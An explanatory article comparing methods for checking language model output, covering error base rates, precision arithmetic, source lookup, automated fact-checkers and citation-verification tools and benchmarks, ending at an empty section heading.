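# Ways of Checking Language Model Output, Compared by Effort and Reliability

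## What a check is and how to measure one

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents, draft legal and medical text and write computer code, and some of the output is wrong. A check is any procedure for judging whether a model's output is right. Examples include looking up a claim, opening a cited paper, running the code, putting the question to a second model and asking an expert to read the answer. These checks differ widely in how much effort they take and how many errors they catch, and people who rely on models disagree about which to trust.

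Language model output needs checking because wrong output usually looks the same as right output. The model's tone is a poor guide. In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Errors that read well

A hallucination is a statement or reference that a model presents as fact but that is false or made up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models hallucinate, gives a good example. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, the citation is correct and most of the sentence is true. But SimpleQA requires that "reference answers should not change over time", so the claim about time-sensitive knowledge is close to the opposite of the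 truth. Even a reader who knows the field would probably accept it.

Code can go wrong just as quietly. Take a short Python function meant to return the median, the middle value of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. For 3, 1 and 2 it returns 2, which is right. For 1, 2, 3 and 4 it returns 3, which is wrong because the median of an even-sized list is the average of the two middle values, here 2.5. Python reports no error, and anyone who tries the function on a list of three or five numbers will conclude that it works.

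Longer output makes this worse. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an opinion piece by an engineer who helps companies modernise old software, describes an AI agent that took five minutes to write 2,500 words of documentation about one module of COBOL, an old business programming language. The customer's experts scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, found them correct and said the documentation looked good. The engineer objects that what a person can verify at a glance tends to be easy for the model too, so a correct opening is weak evidence about the rest.

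### Five different questions

"Is it right?" covers at least five questions, and a check that answers one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The basic question about a factual claim is whether it is true. Answering it requires a source of truth, meaning a record outside the model such as a statute, a dataset, a paper or official documentation. If the model cites a source, one can also check whether the source exists and whether its text supports the claim. Checking the citation doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because a true claim may have a citation to a paper that never mentions it, and a real source may support a false claim if the source is mistaken or out of date.

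On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited a missing or wrong reference for 7.0% of its claims, and that the source did not support the content for 29.5%. They counted a claim as hallucinated if it failed on either ground, which came to 29.6%. Someone who only confirmed that each reference existed would therefore have caught at most about a quarter of the hallucinated claims.

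Checking code means finding out whether it runs and whether it does what the user wanted. Running it catches the cruder inventions. For example, *HalluHard* includes a call to Python's standard function for reading JSON data with an option, `ignore_comments=True`, that the function does not have. Python stops with an error when it reaches that line. The median function runs without error but does not do what the user wanted. Microsoft ranks checks on code by what each one proves. A successful build is the bare minimum. Tests of individual functions show that the code is correct for the cases somebody thought to test, and running the new system beside the old one on live traffic shows that it handles today's workload.

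Omissions are harder to account for. A procedure that checks an answer claim by claim has nothing to flag when the model leaves out an important exception, since every claim it did make may be true.

### Measuring a check

Measuring a check involves four numbers. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real errors that the check catches. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of items that are wrong before the check, so it depends only on the model and the task. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong.

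Suppose a model has made 1,000 claims and 50 of them are wrong, a base rate of 5%. A check with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% then sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check catches 40 of the 50 errors (80%) but also flags 95 of the 950 correct claims (10%). False flags outnumber true ones because there are far more correct claims than wrong ones. Precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so roughly seven flags in ten are false. Automatic citation checkers have this problem in practice.

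In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same check runs on 1,000 claims of which only 10 are wrong, it raises 8 true flags and 99 false ones, and precision drops to about 7%. If 300 are wrong, it raises 240 true flags and 70 false ones, a precision of 77%, though it now misses 60 errors. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little to a buyer whose model makes errors at a different rate.

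Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. The check in the table gives the right verdict on 895 of 1,000 claims. Simply approving every claim would give the right verdict on 950 but catch no errors.

To measure a check, someone has to establish which items are wrong, which is slow and not perfectly reliable. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and judge more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The work took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about whether the source supported the claim, and the team's automatic judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. Like accuracy, this agreement figure does not separate missed errors from false alarms.

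### How often current models are wrong

The base rate of errors varies with the test, the model and whether the model can search the web. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family get only about 1% of claims wrong on an older test of well-documented topics, even without web access. Their own test uses harder questions in law, research, medicine and coding, and follows each with two more turns of conversation. On this test, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, compared with 53.8% and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

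Those averages combine domains in which search had very different effects. Search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases, and the rate rose slightly on coding. GPT-5.2-thinking did a little worse on law with search than without. The averages also mix units, because the coding figures count answers containing at least one invented package or function, while the others count individual claims. Some claims counted as "hallucinated" may well be true, since the term covers any claim that its cited source doesn't support.

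Both models date from late 2025. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and on the remaining 9% or so it gave a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 that is about 12 out of 21, or more than half. Both figures are valid, but only the 12% can serve as a base rate for a person checking answers. A model that declined almost every question could have a very low hallucination rate. A newer model can also make more errors because it declines less often. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1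 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Developers' own headline figures need similar care. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and then changed it back. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe a separate test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, but the company warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use.

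The most helpful figures for ordinary use come from an August 2025 OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in which 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on hard prompts, so the rate in everyday conversation may be lower by now. A base error rate of 5% is a reasonable starting point for everyday questions with web access, but it is far too optimistic for niche questions that demand detailed citations.

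A model's error rate can also depend on whether errors are counted per item or per answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models name nonexistent software packages (ready-made code that a programmer installs). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package named, at 5.02%, but the lowest per answer, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. In prose, the error rate is usually higher per answer than per claim. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and an answer contains ten independent claims, the chance of at least one error is about 40%.

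### What a check costs

The effort of a check consists of building it, running it, waiting for its results and following up on what it flags. People tend to plan only for running it.

Building a check means writing the tests, assembling the reference records or setting up the tool. Microsoft includes money, time, expertise and access to production data in this effort, and rates it from practically nothing for compiling code to high for a trial on live traffic. Running a check can be very cheap. In *HalluHard*, the automatic judge's web searches cost about $0.11 for ten answers, plus the fee for the model that read the results. Waiting time depends on who or what performs the check. A small test may finish in seconds, an expert answers when available, and a trial on live traffic must run long enough for rare cases to occur.

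False alarms take time to follow up. The students in *HalluHard* needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, researching all 1,000 claims in the example would take 83 hours. Researching only the 135 flagged claims would take a little over 11 hours, but about eight of those would be spent on correct claims, and ten errors would still go undetected. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

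An expert who reads a long document and says only that it is fine gives nobody anything to act on. Microsoft recommends giving the expert a list of the rules the model claims to have found and asking them to confirm or correct each one. It asserts that this takes no longer, but gives no timings.

### What people trust

One group of methods relies on a record. The user can look the claim up in a primary source, verify the citations, or use retrieval, which means finding relevant documents beforehand and giving them to the model to answer from. All of these methods depend on a good record existing and on a person or program reading it correctly.

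Programmers can also have a computer run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The result depends on which inputs they choose, as the median function shows, but not on how persuasive the code looks.

When people have no record to consult and nothing to run, they often ask the same model again or ask a different one, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This is quick and needs no source of truth, but two models may give the same wrong answer.

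A competent person, such as a lawyer, a doctor, or a programmer who knows the system, can also read the result. They can notice a missing exception or see that the model answered a different question from the one the user asked. But reading properly takes hours, and the experts with the COBOL documentation stopped after 20 lines.

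## Checking claims against primary sources

Looking up a claim means comparing it with a relevant record. A primary source is the record closest to the fact, such as a statute rather than an article about it. The method's strongest supporters hold that nothing else can settle a factual claim. A model that repeats or defends its answer draws on the same training that produced it, and an expert may remember an old version of a rule. A statute's text stays the same however the user words the question. Anyone can find the same line and dispute the checker's conclusion, and the statute's date shows when the rule applied.

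*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that six models judged claims more accurately when given the passage that human annotators had relied on than when working from memory. The models labelled 1,738 claims, taken from chatbot answers about misleading stories on Japanese social media, as supported, refuted or not enough information. From memory, they scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the three verdicts equal weight. Random guessing scores 0.31. With the passage, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77.

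But in that test someone had already found the right passage. A checker can settle a claim from a record only by finding the right part and reading it correctly. When the models had to choose among extracts from up to ten pages, scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, and the weakest model did hardly better than from memory.

### Looking up a paragraph by hand

The checker splits the answer into single claims, chooses the ones that matter, finds the primary source, compares it with each claim and writes down the verdict. Suppose a user wants to know what it costs to measure the accuracy of a chatbot's biographies, and a model replies:

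FActScore measures the percentage of facts in model-written biographies that Wikipedia supports. Human raters gave ChatGPT a score of 58%, at a cost of about $4 per biography. An automatic version estimates a model's overall score to within 2 percentage points of the human raters' result.

This reply is made up, but FActScore is a real method. Its primary source is the paper that introduced it, *FActScore* (2023) by Min, Krishna and colleagues.

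| Claim | In the paper | Verdict | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score measures how much of a biography Wikipedia supports | Same definition | Supported | 3 |
| ChatGPT scored 58% | 58.3%, for a version from 2023 or earlier | Supported for that version | 1 |
| Rating cost $4 per fact | $4 per biography, each with 26 to 41 facts | Refuted | 3 |
| The automatic version gets under 2% of facts wrong | Its overall score is within 2 points of the human one, but single verdicts are less reliable | Refuted | 6 |
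| It is the best method available | Nothing that could settle this today | Not settled | 2 |

The minutes are illustrative and total 15. The claims about the $4 and the 2% matter most because the user asked about cost, so a checker short on time could check only those two.

Both false claims contain a real figure from the paper. Someone who searched the text for "$4" would find it and might approve the claim, although the true price works out to 10 to 15 cents per fact. The checker has to compare the unit, scope and date as well as the number. Noting the link, passage and date beside each verdict lets the next person recheck it.

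Annotators in a study by Niwa and colleagues spent about three minutes judging each claim, at a cost of $2.50 per claim. They were given up to ten candidate pages and did no searching. The average answer contained 11 claims, so checking all of them would take about 34 minutes. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and checking just those would take under ten minutes.

Technical claims take longer to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, needed more than 400 expert-hours to establish verdicts on 944 claims from AI-written research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim including several rounds of rechecking. In the first round, specialists working in their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims hidden among the others. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, since 120 of them contained a planted error. The specialists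 reached 90.9% after three more rounds, in which they weighed evidence that AI agents had collected.

People also disagree about how closely a source must match a claim. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts' agreement on whether claims were factual was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of the disagreement was about strictness. For example, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence justifies saying that "most states" hold a view. A team can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a standard before it starts checking.

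### Automating the lookup

FActScore automated the manual procedure. One model splits a biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The program then retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a model checks whether they support each fact. The score is the share of facts in a biography that are supported, averaged over all the biographies the chatbot wrote, excluding refusals.

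To test the program, Min and colleagues paid people to do the same job. Where two people labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the chatbot. The best automatic variant for each chatbot came within 2 points of the human score. A close score doesn't show that the program judged each fact correctly, because wrongly approved and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in the average. Flipping a coin for every fact would have come within 9 points for two of the three chatbots, because their true scores were near 50%. FActScore is much more useful for ranking models than for finding the false sentence in a particular answer.

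SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, drops irrelevant facts, runs up to five searches for each remaining fact and judges it against the results. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both programs with their own, BAFE, on 786 facts from biographies, all labelled by three people with full internet access.

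| Method | Agreement with the human majority | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it consulted a single Wikipedia page. It would reject a true statement about who directed an actor's film if the actor's page did not mention the director. BAFE also starts with Wikipedia, but runs one Google search for each fact that Wikipedia does not support. BAFE's better result suggests that SAFE's extra searches mostly added cost and noise.

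A check can have high agreement or accuracy and still miss many errors. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the share of unsupported claims that each method wrongly approved. The detection rate is 100% minus that share. The figures below come from a set of human-labelled answers, while the search counts are averages over two datasets.

| Method | Detection rate | Searches per answer |
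|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 34% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FActScore | 53% | 36 |
| VeriFastScore | 64% | 16 |
| EAVer | 64% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 58% | 0 |

VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims. VeriFastScore speeds this up with a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims together. EAVer groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when the model's confidence is low, and reuses the results.

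In the last row, Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, caught more unsupported claims than SAFE did with 107 searches. Some of the gap may reflect the quality of the models running each program. Even so, a strong model working from memory can catch more errors than a method that finds the right record but reads it poorly. None of these methods caught as many as two-thirds of the errors.

On research reports, SAFE made the opposite mistake, flagging 59% of the supported claims as unsupported in tests by Huang and colleagues. It reads short search snippets, but the evidence for a research claim is often scattered through a whole paper. The team's own agent, DeepFact-Eval, finds relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. It flagged only 12% of the supported claims and judged 83.4% of all claims correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim,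 or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### Claims that no source settles

Checking sources does not settle every claim. Niwa and colleagues reported that annotators could not settle 29% of the 1,913 claims after reading the candidate pages. Another 9% were value judgements, vague comparisons or other statements that no evidence could settle. The annotators did not use PDFs, paywalled pages or sites outside an approved list, so a more persistent search would have settled some of the 29%.

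Fact-checking methods usually separate unproven claims from false ones with a third verdict, "not enough information". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that VeriScore avoids treating every statement as checkable by leaving out claims that cannot be verified. This makes the score fairer, but those claims remain in the answer, and the user must decide whether to cut them, qualify them or rely on them unchecked.

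Negative claims, such as that an agency has not announced something, are especially hard to check. Niwa's annotators looked for an announcement in the candidate pages and marked the claim as supported if they found none. This rule is practical, but finding no announcement in ten pages is weak evidence that none was made.

### Sources that are wrong or written by AI

Records contain mistakes too. When Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that raters had marked as unsupported, they found one where Wikipedia contradicted itself. A table listed one award for a film's director, while the article's text mentioned several.

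When a website publishes a fact that a model invented, a checker may find the page and take it as confirmation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

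AI search tools regularly cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of these tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited sources the researchers could read, they classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the detection program missed nearly a third of a sample of articles from sites known for AI-written content. The study did not measure how often the AI-generated pages were wrong, and some are surely accurate. But a page copied from a model's output gives no independent support to another model's claim.

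Niwa and colleagues set a list of acceptable sources before anyone searched. They admitted government, university and company sites, members of the national newspaper association, and sites that Wikipedia's editors had repeatedly accepted as references. They left out blogs, and also two fact-checking sites whose articles might give away the answer. They approved whole sites rather than individual pages, so a poor page on a respectable site can still get through. A person checking by hand can also follow a page's references back to the original statute, dataset or announcement.

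### Context and omissions

Splitting an answer into separate claims makes each one easier to check but can change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, argued for government regulation. A program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith opposes healthcare regulation, a search could find this and refute the claim, even though the original sentence was true.

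Claimify, a program that extracts claims from text, adds missing context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't show which is meant, Claimify extracts nothing. This avoids a false verdict but leaves the sentence unchecked. Its developers sensibly propose that a claim has enough context if adding more wouldn't change the verdict.

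Supplying the whole answer as context can make a model too lenient when it checks a claim. When Niwa and colleagues gave one small open model the question and full answer along with the claim and its evidence, the share of claims it called supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had instructed it to judge the claim alone. The results for the two commercial models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, changed much less.

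Restoring context doesn't help with half-truths, where the source supports the words of a claim but an unstated condition invalidates it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes judging evidence against the full claim instead of its fragments, but lists half-truths as a separate failure that this method does not solve.

Omissions are even harder to check for, because there is no claim to look up. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a program designed to catch such gaps. It retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, has a model rate each fact's importance, and calculates what share of the important facts the answer covers.

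The result depends heavily on which documents the program retrieves. In their biography test, the retrieved evidence supported at most 14% of any model's claims. Zhao and colleagues, using both Wikipedia and Google, found support for more than 90% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies. The two tests used different models, but a gap that large probably means the evidence in the first was too narrow. A list of "missing" facts drawn from that evidence deserves similar caution. A person can do a simpler version by listing what a complete answer should contain before reading the model's, then looking for each item.

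## Verifying citations

When a model cites a source, the person checking its claim doesn't have to find one, but the citation may also be wrong. The cited work may not exist. It may exist under a different title, with other authors or in another year. Or it may be real and correctly described but not support the claim. Searching a catalogue can confirm that the work exists, and comparing the citation with the catalogue's record can confirm the details. Checking whether the work supports the claim requires reading it, which is much slower. Nearly all the automatic citation checkers described below check only existence and details.

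### How common fabricated references are

The largest estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four repositories. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers. Some real references never match a record because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used the unmatched share from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% on PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

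This method estimates the total number of fake citations without identifying individual ones. The estimate could be too low, because a real title with invented authors counts as a match. It could be too high if authors began citing more material that the databases do not cover. The excess was larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, which suggests language models caused much of it.

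Counting only confirmed cases gives far smaller numbers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises Topaz and colleagues' audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit identified 4,046 fabricated references over about three years, whereas Zhao and colleagues' method gives 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap is probably because the audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if the number led to a different work and the title appeared in no major database. The audit is therefore better evidence of how fast the problem is growing than of how large it is.

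Peer review misses many fabricated references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Detector* that three to five referees had approved each paper. Zhao and colleagues compared bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained.

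Courts have the same problem with invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and its answer was yes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025, but it includes only inventions that somebody noticed. A lawyer can check that a case exists by looking up its volume and page number in the published reports, but must still read the decision to learn whether it supports the argument in the brief.

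### How a lookup works

A lookup usually starts with the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a publication. Entering the code at doi.org should lead to the publication's page. If it leads nowhere, the code is either mistyped or invented. If it works, the checker still has to compare the page with the reference, because models sometimes attach a real DOI to an invented title.

Many genuine references have no DOI. The checker can search for their titles in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs and publication details, or in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that combines Crossref's records with other sources. Semantic Scholar, a free academic search service, indexes more than 200 million papers. DBLP specialises in computer science and PubMed in medicine. A web search is the last resort for reports, software and blog posts that these catalogues do not cover.

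Real references rarely match a record character for character, since authors shorten names and journals have several abbreviations. Programs therefore score how similar the two are. The AtomGPT reference checker, which Neralla and colleagues evaluated, rates the title, authors and venue from 0 to 100 and combines them:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The program reports a score of 80 or more as verified, 60 to 79 as a partial match and anything lower as likely hallucinated. A reference with a real title, invented authors and the right venue scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, a partial match. But if the program fails to extract the authors' names, it uses the title score in place of the author score, and the same reference scores 100 and is reported as verified.

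The program rated 66 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and it verified the other 6. Many of the titles closely resembled real ones, but the authors' names usually matched poorly. Of the 47 references that were rated likely hallucinated and had readable authors, 45 scored below 30 for authorship. A person who searches for a title and stops at the first plausible result would miss the mismatched authors. The test included no genuine references, so it did not measure how often the program wrongly flags them.

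*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which checks details more carefully by comparing each field separately. It looks in its own store of verified references, follows any DOI or link, queries eight databases and then searches the web, stopping as soon as it can confirm the reference. Fixed rules allow for differences in capitalisation and known abbreviations, and language models handle the cases the rules cannot settle. A third verdict, "potential", covers cases such as "Kate" in place of "Katherine" or a page number that no database lists.

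In a test on 2,450 references made from real ones, CiteTracer labelled 1,154 of the 1,156 with planted errors as hallucinated. It gave the same label to 34 of the 1,023 correct references, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. GPT-5.5, given the same audit instructions, caught 96.7% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. CiteTracer labelled 97.1% of 957 fabricated references found in rejected conference papers as hallucinated and the rest as "potential".

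### What automatic checkers catch

Developers often test their own checkers on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares a range of checkers on the same 2,526 references, 1,036 of them genuine and 1,490 with one of 14 types of error. The easy types include dead DOIs and authors called John Doe. Harder ones include a real paper with the wrong authors, or a title that is one word off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". The hardest include complete inventions in which every field looks plausible. Complete inventions made up 40 of the 72 real-world fabrications classified in the paper, but they are a much smaller share of the benchmark because it keeps the types roughly balanced.

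The results below come from a public portion with 1,119 entries. The last column applies the precision formula given earlier, assuming that 2% of references are wrong.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
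| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

At this base rate, 20 of 1,000 references would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch nine or ten of them and also flag 49 correct ones, a precision of about 16%. GPT-5.1 with lookups would catch 19 but also flag 468 correct ones, a precision of 4%. In a list of 50 correct references, it would flag about 24.

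Kim and colleagues call 2% realistic for a conference but stress that it is only an estimate. If the share is closer to the 0.39% estimated for arXiv, Gemini's precision drops below 4%. That figure slightly understates Gemini's precision, because HALLMARK also counts wrong details, which the arXiv estimate leaves out.

The result for the two-stage cascade in the last row is an upper bound. The first stage, bibtex-updater, compares references with database records by fixed rules. The HALLMARK team developed it alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so it may do worse on errors that aren't on the list. Bibtex-updater passes the references it cannot settle to Sonnet 4.6, which can look them up, and the cascade flags any that are still unresolved.

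Sonnet contributed little to that score, clearing only two of the 237 references it received. Flagging all 237 would have given almost the same result.

These rates also vary with the date of the test, the prompt and the age of the papers cited. Given the same prompt, Sonnet 4.6 caught 78.1% of the errors in May 2026 and 91.6% in September. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58.0% to 21.2%, but it also cut the detection rate from 91.4% to 72.0%. Many models working from memory flag any reference they do not recognise, which leads to more false alarms on recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41.1% on papers from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, while Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at about 7%.

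Results can change just as much between sets of references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on one set of real references with planted errors and another of naturally occurring references.

| Checker | Detection, artificial | False alarms, artificial | Detection, natural | False alarms, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
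| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the natural set, so a buyer who had seen only the first result would be badly misled. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set represents the natural one well, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both, but they overlook false alarms. CiteAudit's own checker, which searches the web and scholarly records, performed much more consistently across the two sets, although its developers also built the test.

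Free tools have similar trouble. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 20 sound references, more than a quarter, and missed 15 of the problems. HalRef flagged 53 sound references. The causes included errors in reading references from PDFs and gaps in the databases. With only three documents in the test, one awkwardly formatted bibliography could change the ranking.

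### Why database lookups raised false alarms

In HALLMARK, looking up a reference often made it harder to recognise a real paper. GPT-5.1 could do up to five lookups per reference, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Every database has gaps, so a genuine paper is often missing from at least one.

GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was already high, and lookups raised it by only about seven points. In the May runs, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose much more, from 12.7% when it worked from memory to 43.1% when it could use bibtex-updater as a tool.

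To isolate the cause, Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied three rules to the same results.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when all three searches fail cuts false alarms about fifteenfold, but it misses most errors in which the title is real and the authors or venue are wrong. To catch these errors, bibtex-updater also flags a reference when a record contradicts it, which is how it reaches a detection rate of 82.0% with a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

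A checker that treats a failed request as "no record found" will also flag genuine papers whenever a database is unavailable. Semantic Scholar, for example, was unavailable during the evaluation because it rejected the team's access key.

GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 47.0% of the real papers in the main test, but only 4.5% in a separate set of 341 journal references that ChatGPT had written. In the separate set, it also caught 97.5% of the fabrications and left 22 references undecided. The real papers in that set were journal articles with good database records, so the tool returned few ambiguous results that the model could misinterpret.

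### What counts as a fabricated reference

In four of the 14 error types in HALLMARK, the cited work is real and a reader could still find it, but some details are wrong. The reference may name the wrong conference, present a preprint as a published paper, omit some authors, or give a preprint both a wrong venue and a wrong year. These types make up about a quarter of the benchmark's errors, and whether they count as hallucinations affects which checker performs best.

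Kim and colleagues scored the checkers under three definitions on a separate test portion. Their score combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Treatment of real works with wrong details | Cascade | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors to catch | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Leave them out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Count a flag on them as a false alarm | 0.668 | 0.688 |

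The cascade flags 99.3% of these references, compared with 59.7% for bibtex-updater alone. The higher rate is an advantage when correcting a bibliography but a drawback when looking for invented works.

Conferences also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. Under the 2026 guidance from ICML, a machine learning conference, a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. The guidance explicitly excludes a wrong venue or a swapped author list. ICLR, another machine learning conference, also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL, the main conference on language technology, made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them. A conference that adopts a checker before settling on a definition may reject papers for errors it would otherwise ask authors to correct.

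### Checking that the source supports the claim

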